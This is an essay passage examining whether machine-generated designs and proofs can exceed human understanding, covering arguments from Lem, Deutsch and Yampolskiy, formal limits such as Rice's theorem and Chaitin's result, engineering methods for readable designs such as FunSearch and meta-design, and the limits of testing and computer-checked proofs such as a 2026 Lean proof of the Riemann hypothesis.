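In his non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem discusses "black boxes", devices whose inputs and outputs people know but whose inner workings they don't. He writes that people once understood their own hammers and bows, and that in an industrial society they still understand their devices collectively. He expected that engineers would later build devices that nobody understood.

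Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, takes these black boxes to show that people should not expect to understand anything more intelligent than themselves. But Lem says people won't understand them mainly because understanding "will not be necessary", and expressly not because finding out will be impossible. Someone who wants to cross a ditch can jump it without first calculating the forces in their muscles. Lem is predicting what people will bother to do, and StrongDM's rule against reading its own code fits that prediction rather well.

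About fifty pages later, Lem argues that human understanding does have a real limit. He imagines a machine that produces scientific theories, such as a theory of society. He rejects the view that humans will always be able to follow such a machine, just as children follow Euclid's geometry without being able to invent it. A theory of society would need a great many variables, because no single level, from the individual to the crowd, reliably determines what happens. A reader would first have to learn the theory's language, and might then find single terms of its equations too large to keep in mind. The machine could simplify the theory, but Lem fears that each simpler version would lose part of the content and still be too complicated. He recalls the tale of a king who finds every version of a sage's library too much, whether it arrives as books loaded on camels, a hundred volumes on a mule,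 or a few large books.

Lem gives no reason why a theory simplified enough for the king to understand must have lost all its content. Whether a simplified theory is good enough depends on the questions someone wants it to answer. The version of gravity taught to schoolchildren omits nearly everything Einstein added, but it still answers most questions about falling objects.

Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University who worked on the modularity experiments with Clune, offers two comparisons in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016). The first is to an intelligent alien whose eyes have receptors for a fourth primary colour. People would find it very hard to understand how the alien sees the world, and the alien would find it hard to explain. But people already work with light they can't see. Astronomers photograph the sky in ultraviolet and print the result in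 visible colours. They can build a telescope to do this without knowing what ultraviolet looks like to a creature that sees it.

In the more worrying comparison, Lipson thinks that computers will at some point have as much trouble explaining things to people as a person would have "explaining Shakespeare to a dog". A dog lacks the mental abilities needed to understand *Hamlet*, so more time or background knowledge wouldn't help it. People might also lack abilities needed to understand some machine designs.

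### Pencil and paper

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch rejects the suggestion that some parts of reality are beyond the capacity of human brains. If "capacity" means speed or memory, he replies, people can make up the shortage with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He thinks it can't mean anything else. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and he holds that the human brain is universal in this sense.

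One argument for limits, made by Yampolskiy (2019) in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, is that simple kinds of machine can't recognise some patterns that more complex kinds can. For example, a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether the brackets in a text match if they can be nested to any depth, because it eventually loses count. Writing things down is a good answer to this argument. The same machine can keep count if it has an unlimited supply of paper to write on, and a person with a notebook is already much less limited than one without.

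However, being able to carry out any computation doesn't mean being able to understand it. With enough paper and many lifetimes, a clerk could do every multiplication inside a language model by hand and arrive at the right next word without knowing why it was right. Deutsch would say that people can also create explanations, which may be true but doesn't follow from universality. Understanding in de Regt's sense means recognising what will happen without doing the calculation, so a person has to be able to hold at least an outline of the computation in mind.

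### How much fits in a head

People can hold only a few separate items in working memory at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven, and later estimates are nearer four. But the limit applies to the number of items, so people can hold more information by grouping small items into larger ones.

Programmers shorten binary numbers by splitting them into groups of four digits and giving each group one symbol. The twelve digits 101001110010 become A72, which most people can remember easily. This works for any string of binary digits, but it only divides the length by four, so the 1,800 bits of Thompson's circuit would still take 450 symbols.

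Grouping helps far more when the material has a structure that the reader knows. Lem observed that a good chess player sees the whole board as one coherent system. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to set it up from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master lost nearly all of this advantage. The advantage came from having learned the groups of pieces that occur in games, rather than from a general gift for remembering chessboards.

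Notation works in a similar way. James Clerk Maxwell's 1865 theory of electromagnetism had 20 equations. Physicists later reduced these to four by inventing symbols for quantities that have a direction, and students now learn those four. Grouping has also helped with a machine-made filter, whose 169 pixels Zhou and colleagues could describe as a path, a gap and a border.

Grouping pieces into patterns doesn't work on the random chessboards, and it wouldn't work on a design that has no patterns. Studying such a design for longer would only give a person a longer list of its parts. But a board can also look random to someone who hasn't learned the patterns, so failing to see patterns in a design is weak evidence that it has none.

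### Explanations that must be perfect

Yampolskiy goes further than Lem or Lipson and tries to prove that some decisions of an advanced AI will have no usable explanation. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that no explanation of such a decision can be both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible, and "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human can completely understand a 100 per cent accurate explanation.

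Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that decides on a mortgage using a hundred facts about the applicant. A list of all the facts and the network's weights would be accurate but useless. An explanation giving only the two most important facts is easy to follow, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. He then treats an explanation as a compressed copy of whatever made the decision, and relies on the counting argument, which shows that some strings have no shorter description. An AI could restrict itself to decisions that it can explain, but he thinks it would then make worse ones.

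By this standard, nobody understands a car either. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* suggests a better standard, that an explanation should predict well and make clear where it stops applying. Its example is a differential, the set of gears that lets a car's two driven wheels turn at different speeds. An account of the gears predicts very precisely how they turn while they mesh. It doesn't predict what happens once the teeth wear down, but anyone can see that it no longer applies then. The two-fact explanation of the mortgage also fails this test, because it doesn't tell the applicant when the other 98 facts would change the answer. But somebody could find out by varying those facts and add the results to the explanation.

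Yampolskiy also predicts a barrier for any concept that takes an IQ above 250 to understand, because nobody has ever scored that high. An IQ score only compares people with one another. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, a score expected of about one person in 10²³, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. So nobody has scored that high because of how psychologists built the scale.

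### Three formal results

Three results from mathematics and computer science often come up in this debate, and all of them sound as if they settle it.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, concerns yes-or-no questions about what programs do when they run. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no single checker can answer it correctly for every program.

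Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program ever prints the number 7. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, prints 7 if the answer is no, and prints nothing if the answer is yes. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs. It doesn't stop anyone from understanding a particular program, and many are easy to understand. It also applies equally to programs written by hand and programs found by a search, and people don't conclude from it that hand-written software is incomprehensible.

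Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, introduced the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s. A process is irreducible if there is no substantially quicker way to find out what it will do than to go through every step. His best-known example, Rule 30, uses a row of black and white cells. In the next row, a cell is black in two cases:

- its left neighbour was white, and the cell itself or its right neighbour was black;
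- its left neighbour was black, and the cell itself and its right neighbour were both white.

If 1 stands for black and the first row has a single black cell, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, with no obvious pattern. Wolfram conjectured that there is no real shortcut for computing the middle cell of a distant row, and in 2019 he offered a prize for a proof.

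Even if he is right, anyone who has read the two cases above knows exactly how Rule 30 works. Irreducibility only prevents them from predicting the details quickly. They can still foresee that the pattern will grow by one cell on each side at every step. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction about a burning log. People understand fire, even though perhaps nobody will ever be able to predict which fragment will be the first ember to float west. Wolfram's company used Rule 30 to generate random numbers, where unpredictability is useful. But an amplifier has to respond to similar signals in similar ways, so a search for a good one should reject most designs that behave like Rule 30, at least under the conditions it tests.

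The third result, which Kurt Gödel observed in 1936, is that some short theorems can be proved only with enormously long proofs. One example, in a system of axioms that proves only true statements about whole numbers, is the statement "This statement has no proof in the system with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If it had such a proof, it would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So it has no such proof, and is therefore true. The system can prove it by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof of it, but that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

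Yet the argument in the last paragraph proves the statement in a few lines. It is this short because it assumes that the system proves only true statements, which the system can't prove about itself. Gödel's main point was that moving to a stronger system can shorten a proof enormously. In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos gave a less artificial example, an inference whose proof takes about a page in one kind of logic but would not fit in the universe in a weaker, standard kind. So a proof can be too long to read in one system and easy to follow in another, much as Maxwell's theory got shorter in a new notation.

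None of these results shows that a particular useful device is beyond human understanding. To prove that, someone would have to define "understand" exactly and rule out every concept people might ever invent to describe the device.

### Four different claims

People who call a design "beyond human understanding" may mean any of four things:

- People could not have invented it.
- People cannot follow it even when somebody explains it.
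- Following it would take longer than a life.
- No explanation of it is shorter than the design itself.

There is good evidence that people could not have invented some designs, if "could not" means that the best-placed experts had tried for years without coming close. The amplifiers that outperformed Hashemi's own and the faster way to multiply whole numbers both seem to qualify. But understanding an idea is usually easier than coming up with it. Yampolskiy agrees, though he thinks even the cleverest human might be unable to do either.

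There seems to be no clear case of a design that people can't follow even with an explanation. Harvey struggled at first with the new multiplication algorithm, but Buterin later explained its main idea. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because an explanation that nobody can follow is hard to tell from nonsense. One way round this may be to test the ideas on another AI system, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's chess ideas before any person had understood them. If an idea passed that test and still meant nothing to grandmasters after years of practice, that would be good evidence for Lipson's view. In Schut and colleagues' experiment, all four grandmasters improved.

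Some things would take one person more than a lifetime to read. Qwen3-32B, the language model whose neurons Cammarata examined, consists of about 32 billion numbers, which would take a thousand years to read at one per second without sleep. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 first appeared as 17 million lines of computer-checked code. But a good explanation may skip most of the details, and a profession can share the work. About a hundred mathematicians classified the "finite simple groups", the building blocks of a kind of symmetry, in a proof of more than 10,000 pages.

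The counting argument shows that most possible designs have no complete description much shorter than themselves, but it doesn't show which ones. Chess endings are a plausible example. Computers have found perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from checkmate. In one position, the winning side needs 549 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster understands the moves in such endings no better than a beginner does. Each move brings the win one step closer, but there may be no other explanation for it that is shorter than the computer's analysis, or there may be one that nobody has found.

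The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that it is impossible to prove that a large design has no shorter description. Suppose someone proved from the usual axioms of mathematics that a certain million-bit design has no description under 900,000 bits. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes this about any design, and print that design. The program would itself be a description of the design, and far shorter than 900,000 bits, so the proof must have been wrong. People who fail to find a short description of a large design can therefore never prove that none exists.

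## Engineering methods that keep designs understandable

Explaining a finished design can take years, so it is often easier to build something in a way that lets people explain it. Human engineers divide a machine into parts that interact in only a few ways, and they avoid some designs that would work but would be hard to explain. Researchers have tried several ways of making automatic searches produce designs that people can understand, in some cases without any loss of performance.

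### Hiding decisions

If any part of a machine may affect any other, an engineer with 1,000 parts has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs to consider. Suppose the engineer puts the parts into groups of ten, puts those groups into larger groups of ten, and makes the machine from ten of the larger groups, as in Hora's watches. Each group has 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs of members, and someone working on a single group has to consider only those. The 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 groups have 4,995 pairs in total, a hundredth of the original number.

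Grouping parts works only if parts in different groups affect each other only through their groups. Drawing boxes on a diagram doesn't ensure this. In software, two pieces of a program that never exchange data directly may still rely on the same fact about how the computer stores data.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, used a program that makes an index to illustrate the problem. The program takes lines of text, rotates each one so that every word comes first once ("the old bridge", "old bridge the", "bridge the old"), and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Most programmers would divide it by the steps of the work, with one module to read the lines, another to rotate them, and so on. The lines are stored in memory with four characters packed into each cell, and all these modules rely on that packing, so a programmer who later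 changes it has to change every module.

In Parnas's alternative, each module contains one design decision that the other modules don't depend on. Only the storage module deals with the packing. The others use it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line 7, so changing the packing affects only that module. Programmers call this information hiding.

Counting the modules a change affects is easier than measuring how well people understand a program. Parnas calls it a "subjective judgment" that people can study the second version one module at a time. He also admits that he was wrong to specify the order of the rotations in his description of the rotating module, because this needlessly ruled out a version that produced them already sorted.

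Hiding a module's internals can slow a program down, because the program keeps jumping between modules to fetch single characters. Parnas proposed a tool that would insert a module's instructions wherever the program used them. Modern compilers, which turn the source code that programmers read into processor instructions, do much of this automatically. The boundaries between modules may then disappear from the running program, and Parnas notes that his two versions could be identical once assembled. The second is easier to understand only as source code, so a company that kept just the processor instructions would lose most of the benefit.

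### Working designs that engineers rule out

Digital engineers accept a stricter limit when they use a clock. Suppose an AND gate receives a signal and the inverse of that signal. One of its inputs should always be 0, so its output should be too. But the gate that produces the inverse takes a moment to react. When the signal rises from 0 to 1, both inputs are briefly 1, and a short false pulse comes out. A large circuit produces huge numbers of these pulses, and their timing depends on details such as temperature and wire length.

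In a clocked circuit, engineers can mostly ignore the temporary values that a block of logic produces before its output settles. Memory cells between the blocks take in new values only when the clock ticks, and the clock is slow enough for every block to settle before the next tick. Engineers can therefore describe a block by the value it settles on and check its timing separately.

This rule slows the circuit somewhat. If a signal passes through three blocks that need 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 nanoseconds, the clock can tick at most once per nanosecond, so the signal takes 3.0 nanoseconds to get through instead of 2.4. The clock also uses power. The rule also excludes any circuit that depends on what happens before the signals settle, such as Thompson's tone detector.

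### A limit on the glue

Flint bases a definition on these habits in *Search versus design*. A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer made of other comprehensible artifacts, joined by a limited amount of construction that he calls "glue".

Without the limit, almost anything would qualify. A neural network that labels pictures as cats or dogs has a simple and accurate description (a picture goes in and a label comes out), and it consists of simple additions and multiplications. The difficulty is all in the glue, which is how millions of these operations fit together. With a fixed limit at each level, a person can check a machine of any size by taking one level of one part at a time, and a bigger machine takes longer to check only because it has more steps, not harder ones.

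Flint also warns against dividing a system too early. Software companies sometimes plan an elaborate set of modules before they have built anything. They haven't yet learned how their materials behave, so the descriptions of the modules turn out to be wrong.

### Searching among known parts

The most direct way to get a readable design from a computer search is to restrict which designs it can produce. Engineers choose parts they already understand, specify how the parts may connect, and let the computer vary only the arrangement and the settings. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari designed their gravitational wave detectors this way, and could recognise an optical spring in one.

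Familiar parts aren't enough without rules for connecting them. Thompson's tone detector consisted of ordinary logic gates, but he set no such rules.

The restriction can rule out better designs. Radio engineers who adjust the dimensions of a spiral also choose among known parts, but Chenna's program, which could flip any pixel, found amplifiers better than Hashemi's own. However, a smaller set of designs is quicker to search, so a restricted search may find a better design in the time available.

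### A penalty for complexity

Engineers can also leave the space of designs open and make complicated ones score worse. The objective then becomes

score = performance − λ × number of connections,

where λ sets the price of a connection. Suppose one circuit performs at 95 with 60 connections and another at 93 with 20. If λ is 0.01, they score 94.4 and 92.8, and the search prefers the more complicated circuit. If λ is 0.1, they score 89 and 91, and it prefers the simpler one. The choice changes at λ = 0.05, where 40 fewer connections are worth exactly 2 points of performance.

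Keeping a design understandable may not reduce its performance. In the eight-pixel task, Clune and colleagues' networks performed slightly better with a penalty on connections than without one. But that task had solutions that were both perfect and simple, and a harder problem may not have any.

A penalty on size also doesn't produce an explanation. Mike Wu and colleagues tried to get closer to one with neural networks for medical predictions. They penalised a network by the average number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needed to imitate its answers. A doctor could then read the tree. But on one task the tree and the network disagreed in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, and the tree can't explain the network's answers in those cases. The penalty also made only the network's answers resemble a tree's, so the network could still work differently inside.

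### Searching for a program

Some searches look for a short program that produces the wanted object, instead of looking for the object itself. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is an early example that uses a language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how it works:

1. People write a program that scores solutions, and a skeleton that does the routine work. They leave one function in the skeleton for the search to improve.
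2. The computer picks two earlier versions of that function, favouring high scores and short code, and asks the language model for a better one.
3. It runs the new version, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score.
4. It keeps several separate pools of programs. From time to time it empties the worst half of the pools and restarts each with a good program from one of the others.

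The language model wrote about a million versions for each set of results. The skeleton ruled out many possible programs but improved the results overall, because the model didn't waste attempts rewriting the routine parts and getting them wrong.

One task was to pack items into as few bins as possible, placing each item as soon as it arrived. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum.

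| Rule | Smallest standard problems | Largest standard problems | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bin with room | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.00% |
| Fullest bin with room | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.79% |
| Rules found by FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.03% |

The rule for the standard problems takes only a few lines, and a reader can work through it by hand. If an item of size 30 arrives when one bin has 31 units of space left and another has 90, the rule puts the item in the first. If the bins have 45 and 90 left, it scores them at −40,875 and −4,400 and chooses the emptier one, mainly because it subtracts the fourth power of the gap that would remain in the fullest bin. Choosing that bin would leave a gap of 15, which may be too small for most later items. So the rule fills a bin only when the fit is tight. The code doesn't explain why the rule uses the fourth power rather than the third.

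Reading the code also led to better results. In a problem about sets of points with no three in a line, one program treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three. Romera-Paredes and colleagues checked its solution and found a symmetry they hadn't known about. They then searched only for solutions with that kind of symmetry, and this much smaller space let them tackle larger cases. The original search had already raised a lower bound in this problem from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

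These results beat earlier human ones, but they don't show whether an unreadable solution would have done better still. DeepMind did have such a comparison for the rule that AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, found for Google's data centres. The rule gives each machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c and m are the shares of the machine's free processor capacity and free memory that a job would take. The last two terms add up to least when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both at the same rate. This avoids leaving a machine with idle processors and no memory. DeepMind preferred the rule to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because the rule performed better. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

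*ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a rival system, nevertheless lists this rule among AlphaEvolve's "black-box improvements". That label is hard to accept for a formula with four terms. It is more convincing for AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a faster way to multiply small matrices, which consists of a table of coefficients that nobody can explain. AlphaEvolve had improved a program that searched for those coefficients. People can read the program, but the coefficients it found are no easier to understand than the results of any other search.

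Even when people can read a program, they may not be able to tell which change improved it, since a search often makes several at once. *Large Language Model Based Agent for Automated Discovery in Computational Physics* (2026) describes an agent that records each change with its measured effect and a stated reason. On three physics problems, the agent beat human-designed methods by 3.8, 15.0 and 5.9 per cent. The measured effects are good evidence that a change helped, but the stated reason still needs checking. *A Comprehensive Review of Large Language Models for Nanophotonics* (2026) describes an agent for designing optical components that keeps its search strategies in files people can read. Those files explain how to find a good component but not how it works.

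All these methods need a task that a computer can score automatically, and setting one up can take a lot of expert time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions.

### One program for a family of experiments

A program can also describe a whole family of designs. For example, a few lines of code can draw a regular polygon with any number of sides by repeatedly moving forward and turning by 360° divided by the number of sides. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to experiments with light and called it meta-design. The group, which includes Krenn, published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026.

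The experiments prepare photons, the particles of light, in entangled states, which nobody can describe one photon at a time. In one famous family, measurements find all the photons polarised horizontally or all of them vertically, and the family has a member for 4 photons, 6, 8 and so on. A conventional search designs the equipment for one member at a time, and the computing cost explodes as the number of photons grows. Meta-design instead looks for a program that gives the right equipment for every size:

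1. A computer writes random programs that place sources of photon pairs where light paths cross. Each program contains a number N that sets the size of the experiment.
2. It runs each program for the three smallest sizes and calculates the resulting quantum states. This is the easy direction, much as differentiating a formula is easier than integrating one. Arlt and colleagues produced 56 million examples, using about 50,000 processor-hours.
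3. They train a small language model in the hard direction, to write the program when given the three states.
4. They give the model the first three states of a family they are interested in, collect between 800 and 2,500 programs, and simulate each one, including at two larger sizes that were not in the training.

The model attempted 20 families of states. For six, it wrote a program that was correct at every size tested, and two of those six families had no previously known construction. For another six, the best program matched the three given states but failed on later ones, which isn't surprising because three examples never determine how a pattern continues. For the remaining eight, no program matched all three given states, and for some of these a solution may be physically impossible with the equipment allowed.

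In the successful programs, a reader can see which block of equipment repeats as the experiment grows. Physicists could try to prove that this pattern is correct for all sizes, which a handful of simulations can't establish. But readable code can still produce an untidy design. In one of the families where the pattern broke down, every design included extra crystals that contributed nothing to the result. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) also reports that the model doesn't check its own answers and that nobody had built the new experiments in a laboratory by April 2026.

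### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for important decisions people should use models that they can understand directly, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. One example in *Search versus design* predicts whether somebody will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
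- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can see that this list predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those who have never committed an offence, and can object to that. The same flaw could go unnoticed for years in a large neural network.

Rudin also claims that such models usually lose little or no accuracy. Any set of data is finite, so it can't single out one best model, and many different models will do almost equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. If a model is right about 70 per cent of 1,000 people, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A complicated model that scores one point higher may therefore be no better.

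According to Flint, people give up ease of construction for an understandable model. Finding the best possible short list of rules is a harder computing problem than training a neural network, but researchers only have to develop a good method for it once. He objects that Rudin asks for too much simplicity. People can't understand a 3D printer by looking at it, but they can with a good manual, so a complicated model could be acceptable if the search for it also produced an accurate manual.

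The case for unconstrained search is strongest where people have no simple rules to start from. Flint points out that nobody knew how to write a program by hand that tells cats from dogs, but a neural network can learn to do it. For images, Rudin suggests a network that compares regions of a new picture with similar regions in its training pictures. A person can check these comparisons, but the layers that determine what counts as similar remain opaque.

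Rudin's argument also applies better to predictions about people than to machines. Arrests depend on many things that aren't in the data, so even the best model makes many mistakes and simpler ones can come close to its accuracy. A radio engineer has a simulator that can score any layout accurately, so if a strange pattern loses less power than a spiral, the difference isn't due to chance. A readable pattern may still do just as well, but missing data isn't a reason to expect one here.

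### Engineering rules written as a program

In another approach, called computational engineering, engineers write their own methods down as a program, which calculates a complete design from a list of requirements without needing to search for one. LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines this way.

A textbook formula shows how such a program gets from a requirement to a dimension. The thrust of a rocket engine is roughly

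F = C × p × A,

where p is the pressure in the combustion chamber, A is the area of the narrowest part of the nozzle, and C is a number that depends mainly on the nozzle's shape. For a thrust of 5,000 newtons at a pressure of 5 million pascals, with C = 1.4, the area has to be 5,000 ÷ (1.4 × 5,000,000) square metres, or about 7 square centimetres. The nozzle is then 3 centimetres wide at that point. Other rules use the result to calculate how much heat reaches the wall and how much cooling it needs. An engineer who asks why the nozzle has this width can follow the calculation back to the requirement, and can see without running the program that doubling the pressure would halve the area.

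In June 2024, a 3D-printed copper engine that LEAP 71 had designed this way ran for 12 seconds on a test stand in England and produced about 5,000 newtons of thrust. The test showed that the rules can produce a working engine, but it was too short to show how long the engine would last. It also couldn't show how much performance a less constrained search might have added. The method is poorly suited to finding principles that engineers don't already know, because someone must first know the rules and write them down.

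### Understanding as a requirement

In *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (November 2026), Zhu, Lu and Ding propose that engineers treat human understanding as a requirement from the start, even when people no longer need it to catch the AI's mistakes. The requirement should specify who has to understand what, how deeply, and what would demonstrate that understanding. For instance, an operator might have to interpret an unfamiliar reading and justify calling a specialist.

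This can change what a system does as well as what it explains. In one of Zhu and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an AI has developed a material for storing energy, and tests have shown that it works well enough to use. Two explanations of how it degrades fit all the records equally well. An ordinary project might stop there, but Zhu and colleagues would have scientists and the AI look for an experiment where the two explanations predict different results, while the material stays in use.

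Zhu and colleagues accept that restricting an AI to easily understood methods may make it worse at its task. They suggest, among other things, letting it use whatever works best and maintaining a simpler model alongside it for people to study. Engineers would have to measure how often the two disagree, tell people where the simple model is unreliable, and update it whenever the AI changes. Those checks address Flint's complaint that Wu's decision trees sometimes gave the wrong answer, but not the complaint that a model can match a network's answers and still work differently inside. Zhu and colleagues prefer to use a single model when it can be both good enough and readable.

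The proposal draws on existing tools, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Zhu and colleagues worked through only two invented cases, judged the designs themselves, and write that their effectiveness "remains to be tested". They suggest comparing different systems on the same tasks and measuring whether people can reason about cases they haven't seen.

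## Relying on tests and proofs in place of understanding

When nobody can explain a design, people can still run it many times to see whether it fails, or ask for a proof that it can't. Companies that ship AI-written code without reading it already depend heavily on tests. Tests and proofs can justify a lot of confidence, but each depends on assumptions that somebody has to understand.

### How much a clean record shows

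Suppose a device fails with probability p on each independent trial. Its chance of completing n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when n × p is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim of less than one failure per thousand trials.

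Testing is enough for a can opener, but aviation authorities want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take about 114 years.

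They also considered two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

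The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

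All these calculations assume that the device will face the same conditions in use as in the tests. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Engineers had not protected the software against one number growing too large, because they had worked out that this could not happen on the older rocket. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and the number became too large for the 16 bits allotted to it. The backup computer ran the same program, so both computers failed almost together, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Further successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem, but someone who knew why the number had always fitted could have predicted it.

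Aviation authorities therefore want both tests and an explanation of how the aircraft works. The manufacturer divides the aircraft into systems, works out what happens when each one fails, and tests the parts for failure rates that are high enough to measure. Showing that a pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of running without a failure, or about four months with 100 pumps. If the aircraft can fly safely with one of two such pumps, and the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is less than one in 10 billion.

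To justify multiplying the failure probabilities of separate systems, engineers need to know how the aircraft is built. In 1989 the fan of a DC-10's tail engine burst, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, whose pipes ran close together in the tail. The aircraft would have lost all three even if each had an excellent test record.

DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, sets rules for how code is developed and tested rather than a maximum failure rate. At its strictest level, developers must trace the code to requirements and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Ordinary code can meet these demands, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. They make little sense for a trained neural network, because no one can trace to a requirement why one of its millions of numbers is 0.31 rather than 0.32.

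### Seventeen million lines

A proof can cover every case at once, so it doesn't depend on the number of trials. In formal verification, a computer checks the proof that an artifact meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. Mathematicians use the same method for theorems. For example, a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, a 1611 claim about the densest way to pack equal spheres, was completed in 2014.

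Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A Lean proof consists of small steps, and a program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and what came before. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after several independently written checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a check of nearly 1.5 million separate definitions and results in the proof found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a much shorter version in two editions.

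How long would it take a person to read these? The table assumes one line a minute and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17,000,000 | 142 years |
| Shorter proof, readable edition | 300,000 | 2½ years |
| Shorter proof, compact edition | 76,000 | 7 to 8 months |

A line a minute is a guess, and probably too fast for the compact edition, which packs more into each line. For comparison, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that about 500,000 lines of computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, or about one line every five minutes.

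The proof became more than 200 times shorter in five days, so its original length was a poor guide to how long an explanation would have to be. But someone could still read every line without understanding the proof, just as someone could know every transistor in a processor without understanding how it runs a game. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked this result the least "digested" of three new ones. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told a reporter that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

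People have started trying to understand the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and locates the main difficulty in one estimate about sums over prime numbers. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses but doesn't fully prove any of them.

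Mathematicians can use a theorem without studying its proof, much as programmers use a database without reading its code. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime that was certain to be right only if a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so the test is now certain to be right. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that a proof should be intelligible and give people understanding. Mathematicians do want that from proofs, but "empty" goes too far when the theorem can be used in this way.

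### What a proof leaves out

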